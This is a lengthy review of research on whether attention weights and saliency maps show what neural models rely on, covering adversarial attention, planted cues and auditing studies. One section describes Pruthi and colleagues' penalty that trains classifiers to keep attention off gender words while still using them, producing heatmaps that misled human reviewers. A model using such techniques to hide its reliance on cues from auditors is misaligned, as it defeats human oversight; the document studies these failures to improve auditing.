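In their simplest test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the network needs attention at all by training networks in which every position always gets the same weight. On AG News (world or business news), F1 was 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with learned ones. On the hockey and baseball posts, it was 0.934 and 0.942. Learned weights helped more in predicting diabetes from discharge summaries, where F1 was 0.706 with uniform weights and 0.775 with learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the first two tasks from the debate, on the grounds that attention is not explanation "if you don't need it".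 This removes some of Jain and Wallace's most striking evidence, the very low correlations on the hockey and baseball posts. But it doesn't help someone who has a heatmap from such a network, because the network produces a heatmap whether or not the attention layer is useful.

Next, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. The networks produced similar attention weights on single sentences from film reviews. On discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely, so it means little that an adversarial search also found very different weights for those summaries. But if retraining alone changes the attention weights, either the networks rely on different words or the weights are partly arbitrary, and this test doesn't distinguish between those explanations.

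In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the BiLSTM with a small network that treats each word separately, as Jain and Wallace's simple encoder does, and forced it to use weights from an outside source, such as those the BiLSTM had learned. If the BiLSTM's weights mark words that are informative in themselves, the small network should do well with them.

| Source of the small network's weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | IMDB film reviews |
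|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Learned by an ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The figures are F1 scores. On all four tasks, the small network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Adversarial weights did much worse, except on the anemia task (deciding whether a patient's anemia is acute or chronic). Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception to the data, in which most cases are chronic and a handful of telltale words tend to identify them, making the useful weights hard to replace. The adversarial weights for anemia therefore stayed closer to the ordinary ones than on the other tasks. Uniform weights scored 0.873 on anemia, which also left the test little room to distinguish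 good weights from bad.

The adversarial weights in the last row come from the fourth test, which meets the challenge set by their own first argument. Here a single network has to produce misleading weights for every text. It learns by minimising

> TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where b is the ordinary network and a is the adversary. TVD is again the difference between their outputs, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the adversary's weights are from the ordinary ones, and λ sets how much that distance is worth. On IMDB, one adversary's weights reached an average JSD of 0.62 from the ordinary weights, out of a possible 0.69. Its outputs differed from the ordinary network's by only 0.022, and its F1 was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary network. Diabetes was harder. F1 held at 0.775 up to a JSD of 0.41, but had fallen to 0.690 by the time the JSD reached 0.65.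 Searching text by text, as Jain and Wallace did, makes attention look considerably easier to manipulate than this. Still, Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that most of their own results support the claim that it is easy.

The guide test is the paper's strongest evidence in defence of attention. It shows that ordinary training tends to put weight on words that predict the label, so the weights are not arbitrary. But the small network succeeds because the words are related to the labels, which reveals little about what the BiLSTM does with those words. Weights on a spurious cue would easily pass the test. If most surgeons in the training data are men, weights that pick out "he" and "she" will guide a small network very well.

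On IMDB, the adversary classifies reviews as well as the ordinary BiLSTM, with an F1 of 0.905, but its attention weights guided the small network to only 0.700, well below the score with uniform weights. Its heatmap therefore highlights words that are of little use by themselves. Ordinary training does not seem to produce such networks on these tasks, but an auditor who receives a finished model may not know how its developers trained it.

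### A classifier trained to keep attention off gender

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary only had to move its attention weights elsewhere. A developer who wants to hide a model's use of a cue has a narrower aim, which is to keep the weight off certain words. Pruthi and colleagues set out to build models that do this, using a task close to a real audit. They trained classifiers to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using biographies from De-Arteaga and colleagues' dataset. The biographies are short, between 18 and 194 tokens according to *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019). Those of the two professions use similar words, and more than 80% of the surgeons were men. To make gender even more predictive, the researchers removed nine in ten of the women among the surgeons and nine in ten of the men among the other physicians.

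They then added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

> R = −λ log(1 − αᵀm)

The vector m has a 1 for each gender word, such as "she" or "Mr.", and a 0 for every other word, so αᵀm is the total attention on gender words. If that total is 99%, the penalty is 4.6λ. At 50% it is 0.69λ, and at 1% it is 0.01λ. The penalty depends only on the attention on gender words, so the network can still use gender without being penalised if it keeps that attention low.

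For BERT, the researchers tried two versions of the penalty. One penalised the attention on gender words averaged over all heads. The other penalised the head with the most attention on those words, because an auditor might look at a transformer's attention heads one by one. The table gives the results for λ = 1.

| Network | Accuracy without gender words | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary attention on gender words | Accuracy with penalty | Attention on gender words with penalty |
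|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors and attention only | 93.8% | 96.3% | 51.4% | 96.2% | 1.3% |
| BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.7% | under 0.01% |
| BERT, average over heads | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | under 0.001% |
| BERT, highest head | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.4% | under 0.001% |

Attention on gender words fell to almost nothing, and accuracy barely changed. The two BERT rows also show how much an attention figure depends on how attention is summarised across heads. Before any manipulation, gender words received 13.9% of the attention on average, but 99.7% in the head that attended to them most.

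#### How the networks manage it

Pruthi and colleagues found two workarounds. In one, a BiLSTM copies information from one position to its neighbours before the attention layer. They tested this on an easier task, identifying the gender of the person in a Wikipedia biography, where the labels came from the pronouns alone. They trained a BiLSTM with the penalty, then set its remaining attention on pronouns to zero. It still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly, so the information had to be reaching the output through other positions.

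The network with only word vectors has no way to pass information between words. When the researchers zeroed its attention on pronouns, its accuracy fell to about 50%. It had still been using the pronouns directly, despite giving them a tiny weight, because their vectors had grown considerably during training. A vector with a weight of 0.01 contributes as much as it did with a weight of 0.5 if it becomes fifty times as long.

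In BERT, the researchers blocked the first workaround by letting gender words attend only to one another, and the remaining words only to one another. Only the special marker BERT uses for classification could attend to both groups. The penalty still worked, but the researchers traced the workarounds only in the simpler networks.

Different starting values also led to different workarounds. One task required a network to output a sequence in reverse order, so the researchers knew which input position each output depended on. The penalty cut attention on those positions from 94.1% to 0.01%, while accuracy stayed at 99.8%. A network with uniform attention reached only 88.1%. Some of the manipulated heatmaps were off by one or two positions, while others put all the attention on the first position. Learning to work out the true positions from one of these heatmaps would not enable an auditor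 to do so from the others.

#### Why the cue must still be in use

The penalty lowered attention to gender words without stopping the networks from using them, as Pruthi and colleagues show with the second column of the table. BERT reached 95.0% without gender words, while the manipulated BERT scored at least 97.2%. The gender words must account for the difference, because they are the only thing the weaker model lacked.

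This argument depends on the size of the gap. In the surgeon task the gap is about two percentage points, or roughly 110 of the 5,037 test biographies, and the argument assumes that the model without gender words was as good as such a model can be. In the pronoun task BERT reached 72.8% without pronouns and 99.8% or more with the penalty, which leaves almost no doubt. But accuracy does not measure how many individual predictions would change if someone swapped "Ms." for "Mr.", because a model can use gender on a biography it would have classified correctly anyway.

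The argument fails in some cases. One task was to predict from a reference letter whether a graduate school had admitted the student, with the student's rank and percentile as the forbidden words. The BiLSTM with the heavier penalty scored 74.2%, against 74.7% for one that never saw the ranks, so it may well have stopped using them. In another task, the researchers appended an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each film review and forbade attention to the review. BERT kept its accuracy of about 90%, but the word-vector network fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, no better than guessing. Low attention on a cue can therefore mean that the network has stopped using it, but the heatmap looks the same whether it has or not.

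#### What people made of the heatmaps

The researchers showed three graduate students, who did not know about the project, biographies with a BiLSTM's predictions and highlighted words, and asked whether they thought gender had influenced each prediction. The students saw 50 examples from an ordinary network, 50 from a network trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and 50 from one trained with the penalty. All three networks were about 96% accurate, which they could not have been without using gender.

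The students said that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary heatmaps, and 0% when they saw either kind of manipulated heatmap. They also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions. The ordinary heatmaps scored 3.00 and the penalised ones 2.67. Wiegreffe and Pinter's heatmaps scored 1.00 because they usually put all the weight on one uninformative word. The penalised network kept its weight on sensible words such as "medicine", so its heatmaps were plausible but not faithful.

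Three students is a small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement), and the result is unsurprising because the highlighting was their only evidence. The study shows that the students trusted the highlights. Nobody measured how many of those predictions depended on gender, so the 66% should not be read as the true rate of gender influence or as evidence that the ordinary highlights were correct.

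A developer could also hide a cue from attention without meaning to deceive anyone. Someone who wanted a fairer classifier might reasonably penalise attention to gender words, which would mean using the same formula. They would see attention to those words fall to zero and accuracy stay high, and could sincerely report that the bias was gone.

### Whether ordinary training can open the same gap

Attention weights can also mislead without an added penalty. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) attribute this to "combinatorial shortcuts". The layers after the attention layer receive the vectors multiplied by the weights, so the pattern of weights can itself carry information. In an extreme case, the attention layer might give the most weight to the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The next layer could then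 classify each review by the position of that word, regardless of what the word is.

To see whether this happens, they trained classifiers on IMDB reviews and restricted attention to the first five tokens of each review and four added tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D". The added tokens were the same for every review, so they contained no evidence about sentiment, but the query encoded the whole review. In the simpler of two designs, the trained network put 68.0% of its attention on "A" in positive reviews. In negative reviews it put 0.1% on "A" and a total of 93.4% on the other three letters. The query had encoded the sentiment, and the choice of letter transmitted it to the rest of the network. The particular letters may reflect the pretrained word vectors, in which "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad".

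The letter "A" appears in both positive and negative reviews, but someone reading this heatmap would conclude that it makes a review positive. Pruthi and colleagues' networks used a cue while giving it almost no weight, whereas this network puts most of its weight on something that was never a cue in the data. The setup pushed the network towards this solution, because the query could read everything but the attention could highlight almost nothing useful. The figures also come from the training reviews. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find such a code, but not how often it does so when the whole text is available to highlight.

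Bai and colleagues offer two remedies. The first trains the later layers with random attention weights, freezes them, and then trains the attention layer, so that the two cannot jointly learn to encode the label in the attention weights. The second multiplies each example's loss by P(y)/P(y|m), where y is the label and m is the pattern of attention weights. With balanced classes, an example whose pattern predicts the correct label with 95% certainty counts about half as much as usual (0.5/0.95), while one whose pattern predicts the wrong label with the same certainty counts ten times as much (0.5/0.05). Random pretraining cut the attention on the four letters to between 3% and 21%. Reweighting left about 20% on them in the more complex design, but the share was nearly the same for positive and negative reviews (20.5% and 20.8%), so it no longer revealed the label.

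They also found the problem in L2X, a published method for explaining another model's verdicts. One network selects a few words from a text, and a second learns to reproduce the verdict from them. In one version the selecting network also received the verdict. When Bai and colleagues gave its ten selected words from each IMDB review to the model that L2X was supposed to explain, the model repeated its original verdict only 48.8% of the time. The selections often consisted of words like "and". With random pretraining the figure rose to 97.1%. (On images of handwritten digits the same remedy made things worse, lowering it from 94.9% to 66.3%.)

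This casts some doubt on the guide test. The BiLSTM that supplied the weights had read the entire text, so its weights could have encoded the label for the small network as well as pointing to informative words. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results do not distinguish between these two effects.

A related problem affects models designed to show the reason for each prediction by having a selector extract a snippet and a predictor see nothing else. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that training the two parts together can create a spurious cue that is not in the original data. If the selector happens to pick full stops slightly more often from positive reviews, the predictor learns that a full stop means "positive", which rewards the selector for picking more of them. In one beer review, which they admit they cherry-picked, the selector extracted a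 single full stop and the predictor correctly answered "positive".

Their main demonstration is less direct. They had a selector pick a random 10% of each review, and the predictor still reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A classifier trained on full reviews got only about 58% from the same snippets, so they contained little real evidence. The predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had largely memorised accidental patterns. The experiment shows how readily a predictor picks up meaningless features, which is the first step in the loop, but it doesn't show that the selector and predictor had developed a shared code.

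### Attention weights and effects in recent transformers

Research from 2025 and 2026 confirms that raw attention weights are a poor guide to effects, but also finds that they contain a good deal of information about them. Attention sinks are one reason the raw weights are a poor guide. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that in models that answer questions about images, the same image patches acted as sinks whether the model was processing the word "knife" or the word "cup". In an example from *VisiPruner* (2025), when sink patches were removed, about 95% of their attention went to sinks in the text before the image, and hardly any went to the rest of the picture.

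The conclusions an analyst draws from attention depend heavily on how they combine the weights from dozens of layers. Attention rollout, a popular method, multiplies the layers' attention matrices to add up every route by which information could travel from a word to the answer. Another method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much information could flow from the word to the answer. Jin, Dong and Li (2026) tested both methods in *RIFT* on four small language models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. They replaced one word of the prompt at a time with a similar word and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They then checked whether each method ranked the words in the same order as the measured changes did.

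Rollout's rank correlation with the effects was between 0.03 and 0.37, and flow's was between −0.12 and 0.19. Both mostly measured how early a word came in the prompt. In the Qwen3 models, flow ranked the words exactly from first to last in 383 of 384 prompts. This happens because early words have far more routes to the answer. In a model with 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the word just before the answer position and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a word 100 positions back.

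Jin and colleagues propose scoring each word by only its strongest route. They treat each attention weight as the conductance of a wire, so a weak link has a high resistance, and the strongest route is the one with the lowest total resistance. This score had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the effects of replacing words, while the effects of two different random replacements of the same word correlated with each other at only 0.59 to 0.71. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the score ranked the word containing the answer first in 115 of 128 prompts.

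The attention weights therefore held the information, and rollout and flow obscured it. But the study used look-up tasks, in which the model had to find a word or letter in the prompt and repeat it, and this is about the most favourable case for attention. In the synthetic prompts, the correlation dropped to between 0.19 and 0.33 among words outside the relevant record. The study also does not show that the strongest route would reveal a cue like the length of an answer, which is not located in any one word.

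Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, also combine the weights more selectively, but they use experiments to decide how. For each of 2,000 example prompts, they removed random parts of the text 32 times and recorded how the probability of the model's response changed. They then learned a coefficient for each attention head, so that the weighted sum of a passage's attention would predict the effect of removing that passage. On new texts, this predicted the effects about as well as methods that remove parts of each text many times. A simple average over heads did quite poorly, particularly for the model Phi-3.5-mini.

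This is probably the best current case for using attention as evidence, and it answers part of the old complaint by showing that some heads do track what the model uses. But identifying those heads took 64,000 runs with text removed, so the support for the method comes from interventions. The coefficients also apply to only one model. If a developer retrained it with a penalty like Pruthi and colleagues', its heads might no longer track the same things, and an auditor would have to repeat the removals. In their review of the field, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) similarly conclude that attention maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which interventions then have to test.

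In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word. It used the word anyway in 624 cases. The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 89.6% of these failures, but also in 92.6% of the successes. An earlier version of the paper had not checked the successes, and the failures alone seem to support the natural explanation that naming the forbidden word draws the model's attention to it. The attention figures average over all heads, so they could mask a few informative ones. Comparing the model's outputs with and without the instruction was more informative. The instruction made the forbidden word more likely in 27.2% of the failures and in only 12.8% of the successes.

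## The view that saliency maps expose shortcuts, tested on planted cues

A saliency map estimates how each word or pixel affected the output, which attention weights don't show. A high score on a hospital tag should therefore mean that the tag affects the diagnosis.

### Gradients, Grad-CAM and blurring

The simplest saliency map is a gradient map, which gives pixel i of an image x the score

> |∂F_c(x) / ∂x_i|

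where F_c(x) is the model's score for class c. The map is cheap, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. But a model that is already certain may barely respond to a tiny change in any pixel, even one it depends on.

SmoothGrad makes the map less noisy by averaging the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a baseline image, often all black, to the real image. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network.

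Grad-CAM gives a coarser map. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect patterns. Each filter k in a late layer produces a grid Aᵏ showing where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over that grid to get a weight α_k, adds up the weighted grids, and keeps the positive part:

> map = max(0, Σ_k α_k Aᵏ)

It then stretches the result to the size of the image.

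Perturbation maps change part of the input and run the model again. For a policy that acts on an image x, a common version blurs one spot at a time:

> x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · blur(x)
>
> S = ½ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

The mask M equals 1 at the centre of the blurred spot and fades to 0 around it, and z(x) contains the policy's raw scores for the possible actions, before softmax turns them into probabilities. Suppose a driving policy gives "brake" a score of 2.0 and "continue" a score of 0.5. If blurring the brake light on the dashboard changes these to 0.4 and 0.9, the light scores ½(1.6² + 0.4²) = 1.36. If blurring a tree only lowers "brake" to 1.9, the tree scores 0.005. Researchers have often used maps like this to explain game-playing agents. LIME, another perturbation method, removes many random combinations of parts and fits a linear model to predict the output based on which parts remained.

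Perturbation maps come closer to testing reliance than attention maps do, because each blurred spot is a small intervention. But blurring is not always the change an auditor cares about. An unlit brake light still looks unlit when blurred, so it would score almost zero even if the light being off was what kept the policy from braking.

### Shortcuts that maps have exposed

People have also used saliency maps to find bad models. Adebayo and colleagues cite the best-known case, in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used LIME in 2016 to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Ribeiro's team had chosen the training photographs to produce this fault, so they knew what the map should show.

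In another famous case, nobody had planted the shortcut. A saliency map for a classifier that distinguished horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, which turned out to be more common in one class than the other. The map was made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes how this became a standard example of a map revealing what a model had learned.

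Success stories like these don't show how often saliency maps miss a shortcut or highlight something the model ignores. Counting those errors requires models whose shortcuts are already known.

### Planting a cue

Nobody knows exactly which features an ordinary trained model uses, so there is no correct map to compare its saliency map with. To get around this, researchers plant a cue by adding a mark to the training examples of one class, then train a model and confirm that it uses the mark.

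Adebayo and colleagues planted cues in the data for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. The cue was a small text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. In the bone-age task, for example, they put the tag "MGH" on the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

A model does not always use a planted cue, so they also measured a spurious score. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how often the model switched to that class. A model with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, and one with a score below 0.1 for every cue and every class counted as normal. The maps are judged against this ground truth, which comes from changing inputs and observing the output.

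For a model that relies on the cue, they defined the correct map as one that highlights only the cue. This is somewhat too strict. A high spurious score means that adding the tag is usually enough to change the answer, but the model may still use the bones when the tag is there. A map that highlighted both could therefore be accurate and still get a lower score.

### Confirming a suspected cue

They compared maps using a standard measure of visual similarity and treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover the three tasks, and "gradient methods" means plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

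| Maps compared | Tag, gradient methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, gradient methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-reliant model and correct map, cue present | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Normal model and the same correct map, cue present | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 | – | – |
| Cue-reliant model and normal model, cue present | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |
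| Cue-reliant model and normal model, cue absent | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |

The first row shows the results for a known cue. When the model relied on the tag and the tag was in the image, the maps highlighted it, and the results for stripes were similar. The maps largely failed on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew where to look. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise anyone checking for a visible cue to use an image that contains it and to compute the map for the class the cue predicts.

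Text allows a more exact test, because we can check whether a map ranks the planted words at the top. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) starts from the problem that saliency methods disagree. In one film review, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and a fourth gave it a middling score.

The experiment added examples containing made-up words to a dataset of film reviews and a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, enlarging each by 20%. In the simplest version, a single made-up word determined the label. In a harder version, that word indicated the label only if another special word was also present. In the last, two words appeared together and their order determined the label.

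Bastings and colleagues checked in two ways that the models had learned these rules. On new texts that all contained the cue, every model trained with it was at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. The researchers then measured each map's precision, the share of its top-ranked words that were planted, using the top word for the simplest cue and the top two for the others.

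| Method | LSTM, one-word cue | LSTM, two-word cues | BERT, one-word cue | BERT, two-word cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

(The LSTM is a recurrent network like those in the attention studies. The last two rows show one good configuration of each method.)

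The length of the gradient identifies the planted words almost perfectly in BERT but poorly in the LSTM. Gradient times input is perfect on the LSTM's one-word cues, but its precision can drop to 0.35 when the cue has two words. A word's gradient is a vector, and averaging its components instead of taking its length cut precision in BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues think this averaging explains why another team found single-word shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time.

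A method's success on one architecture is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another. Anyone using saliency maps on a new kind of model should first plant a cue in that model and check whether the map highlights it. Even then, this protocol measures only how well maps confirm a cue, because every map it scored came from a model that had learned the cue and was reading a text that contained it. It could not detect cases where a map highlights a cue the model does not use.

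### Accusing an innocent model

The normal models had passed the test for ignoring the tag, but when they were shown images containing it, their maps still resembled the map that highlights only the tag (first table, second row). On the dog photographs, the plain gradient maps of normal models matched that map slightly better (0.76) than those of models that relied on the tag (0.71). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it.

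Clark and colleagues investigated what makes a saliency map highlight a region. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each, under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, and in the third, none did.

The networks from the first condition used the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture, was 0.92 when the watermark was still more common on dog pictures and 0.79 when it appeared equally often on both. Networks from the second condition scored about 0.89 on every test set.

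The researchers then made maps for each test picture with and without the watermark, using five methods, including the version of LRP from the horse example. For all three kinds of network, pixels in the watermarked area were about twice as important as the average pixel when the watermark was there, and about average when it was not. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the network came from the first or the second condition explained 2% to 3%. Networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most importance.

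This undermines the horse example. The map highlighted a watermark that was related to the label, but it might well have highlighted the watermark even if the two had been unrelated.

One possible defence of saliency maps is that they measure influence, and a feature can influence a model without being informative about the label. A watermark could disturb a network trained without one, and the AUROC of such networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the pictures had it. A network can also use an uninformative watermark to infer what lies underneath it, as Clark and colleagues point out. In either case the map would correctly show influence, but an auditor would be wrong to read it as proof of a shortcut.

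This defence doesn't explain what happened when they reversed the colour code, so that large numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the retrained networks performed about as well. But with LRP and with Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients, the watermark now lowered the importance scores of the area it covered. A second variant of LRP and an older method called deconvolution still highlighted it. The reason may be that the formula for integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, pixels with small values get small scores whatever the network does with them.

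The experiment used one type of convolutional network and default settings, so the percentages may not carry over to other models. All five methods did give the watermark slightly more importance in the networks that had learned to use it, but the difference was too small to see in a single heatmap.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Auditors who suspect that a model relies on the hospital tag can choose an X-ray that has one, but if they have never thought of the tag, they may look only at X-rays without it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated the second case by comparing the saliency maps of cue-reliant and normal models on images that lacked the cue. If the maps were very similar, auditors would have no warning that a model relied on the cue.

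They conclude that the maps gave no reliable warning, but their numbers support this less clearly than the paper suggests. Except for those from guided backpropagation, the maps had a similarity of 0.22 to 0.42, which is mostly weak by the paper's own standard. So the maps did differ, but maps from two normal models trained from different starting values might differ as much, and the comparison does not include such a pair. In any case, an auditor usually has only one model, and would have to notice that its map was odd without a normal one for comparison.

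Their study of 200 people is closer to that situation. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. All participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one group about possible spurious signals. The study compared predictions alone with three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images, and TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the auditor supplies.

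Without a warning, people gave a model that relied on a cue a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 with each kind of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, and the paper reports the difference as statistically significant, but a median of 3 does not mean they rejected the model. With a warning, the median was still 3 for SmoothGrad and fell to 2 only for TCAV, which requires someone to name the cue in advance.

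Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that maps contain much more evidence of unknown cues than these results suggest. They object in particular to the similarity measure. They built one set of ideal artificial heatmaps and another of pure noise, and the test for unknown cues gave 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise. Because the measure cannot distinguish ideal maps from noise, we can conclude little from its scores for maps of intermediate quality.

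Their alternative replaces the human reader with a trained detector. For each planted cue, they trained 200 image classifiers on simple computer-drawn shapes, 100 that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They then trained the detector to predict from a single heatmap whether the classifier relied on the cue. The detector was trained on heatmaps from 140 of the classifiers and tested on heatmaps from the other 60, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

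With integrated gradients, the detector was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second dataset, it was at least 98% accurate even on images from unrelated classes that lacked the cue, though a person sees nothing unusual in their heatmaps.

Adebayo and colleagues' strongest claim therefore fails, because saliency maps can carry information about a cue that isn't in the image. But the detector had learned from 70 models that relied on the cue it was looking for, and an auditor who has such models already knows about the shortcut. The experiment would be evidence that maps can reveal unsuspected cues if a detector trained on squares and stripes could also recognise a model that relied on a different cue.

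#### When the cue is missing from the picture

A model that relies on a spurious cue can also make errors when the cue is missing, and a saliency map can't highlight a missing cue. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the sheep pictures. The network then often mistook sheep without a square for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. An auditor might conclude that the network had looked at the animal and misjudged it, when the missing square caused the error.

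Clark and colleagues' results show the same limitation. In their first condition, a missing watermark was evidence for "cat", yet the saliency maps gave only average importance to the area where the watermark would have been.

Bacha and George look for the missing cue in the training data. For a given test image, they find the training images whose gradients with respect to the network's parameters point in the direction most similar to the test image's gradient. Training further on such an image should reduce the error on the test image. They then compute how this similarity changes with each pixel of the training image, which gives a map of the training image instead of the test image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the maps highlighted the squares. When they varied the share of training images with a square, the square's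 importance in the maps rose with the network's errors on sheep.

This is a promising way to find a cue that nobody has thought of, but it requires the training data, which outside auditors often lack. A bright red square is about the easiest cue to notice. Given Clark and colleagues' findings, it is also worth checking whether a training map would highlight a square that the network ignored.

#### Combining many maps

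People usually inspect heatmaps one at a time, so they may miss patterns that appear only across many examples. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) automates the search for recurring sounds that affect a classifier, without requiring anyone to name a suspected cue. The method silences random parts of a recording, estimates how much each 0.1-second segment affects the classifier's output, and keeps the top 10%. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 recordings of the same class. The method keeps a description if at least three of the six models support it.

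To test it, they trained a classifier on each of five pairs of sounds that naturally occur together, such as applause with laughter and birdsong with wind. They counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier did significantly worse without the accompanying sound. By this test, four of the five classifiers had learned one. For running water, which was paired with speech, recall (averaged over the target and the other classes) fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when nobody was speaking.

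The method identified three of the four shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for water. For birdsong, it reported only "continuous sound", which an auditor could recognize as wind by listening to the recordings. The fifth classifier was trained on barking dogs with ticking clocks but had not learned to use the ticking, and the method did not report it.

This is the best evidence so far that saliency methods can lead an auditor to an unsuspected cue. The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Classifiers trained without the accompanying sounds also produced no false alarms, but their recordings seem to have excluded those sounds, so there was no laughter to flag by mistake. The main remaining control is the dog classifier, but a ticking clock may be too faint to stand out. The method also suggested "explosion" for one of the clean applause classifiers, because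 the audio-language models had misidentified the clapping.

### Masking what the map picks out

An auditor can check whether a model relies on the region a saliency map highlights by changing that region and seeing how the output changes. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, using photographs of faces and birds, chest X-rays, tissue samples and skin lesions. In each dataset, they made the label correlate with another attribute, such as a patient's sex or the medical centre that supplied the sample.

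The researchers compare saliency maps from three models: the model under audit, one trained on the same task with balanced data, and one trained to predict the attribute. Regions count as shortcut regions if the audited model and the attribute model both emphasise them, even after the researchers correct for what the balanced model emphasises. Task regions are those that the audited model shares with the balanced model, after a similar correction for the attribute model.

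They then masked an eighth of each image. Masking task regions reduced accuracy more than masking random ones in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and architecture, so the task maps had highlighted something the models used.

Masking the shortcut regions often left accuracy unchanged or improved it. If those regions carried the shortcut, masking them should also have narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups. The gap narrowed on chest X-rays but widened on the bird photographs, where the shortcut was the background, and on the tissue samples.

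These results don't prove that the shortcut maps were wrong, because masking an eighth of a picture leaves most of a forest or lake in view, and the mask itself may disturb the model. But the maps alone gave no sign that masking the two kinds of region would have such different effects. The method also needs a label for the suspected attribute, so it can show where a known shortcut might be in the image but can't find one that nobody has labeled.

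## The view that matching human gaze shows a policy uses the right features

A saliency map estimates what influenced a policy, but someone still has to judge whether the highlighted regions are the right ones. For policies that drive or play games, researchers can compare the map with where a skilled person looked while doing the same task.

### The case for using gaze

The eye sees fine detail only in a small area at the centre of view, so people must look directly at whatever they need to see clearly. Skilled people do this quickly and accurately. A good driver approaching a junction looks at the traffic light and the pedestrians, and has no reason to check the dashboard brake light before braking. If a policy's map is bright in the same places, the policy is probably using the same features.

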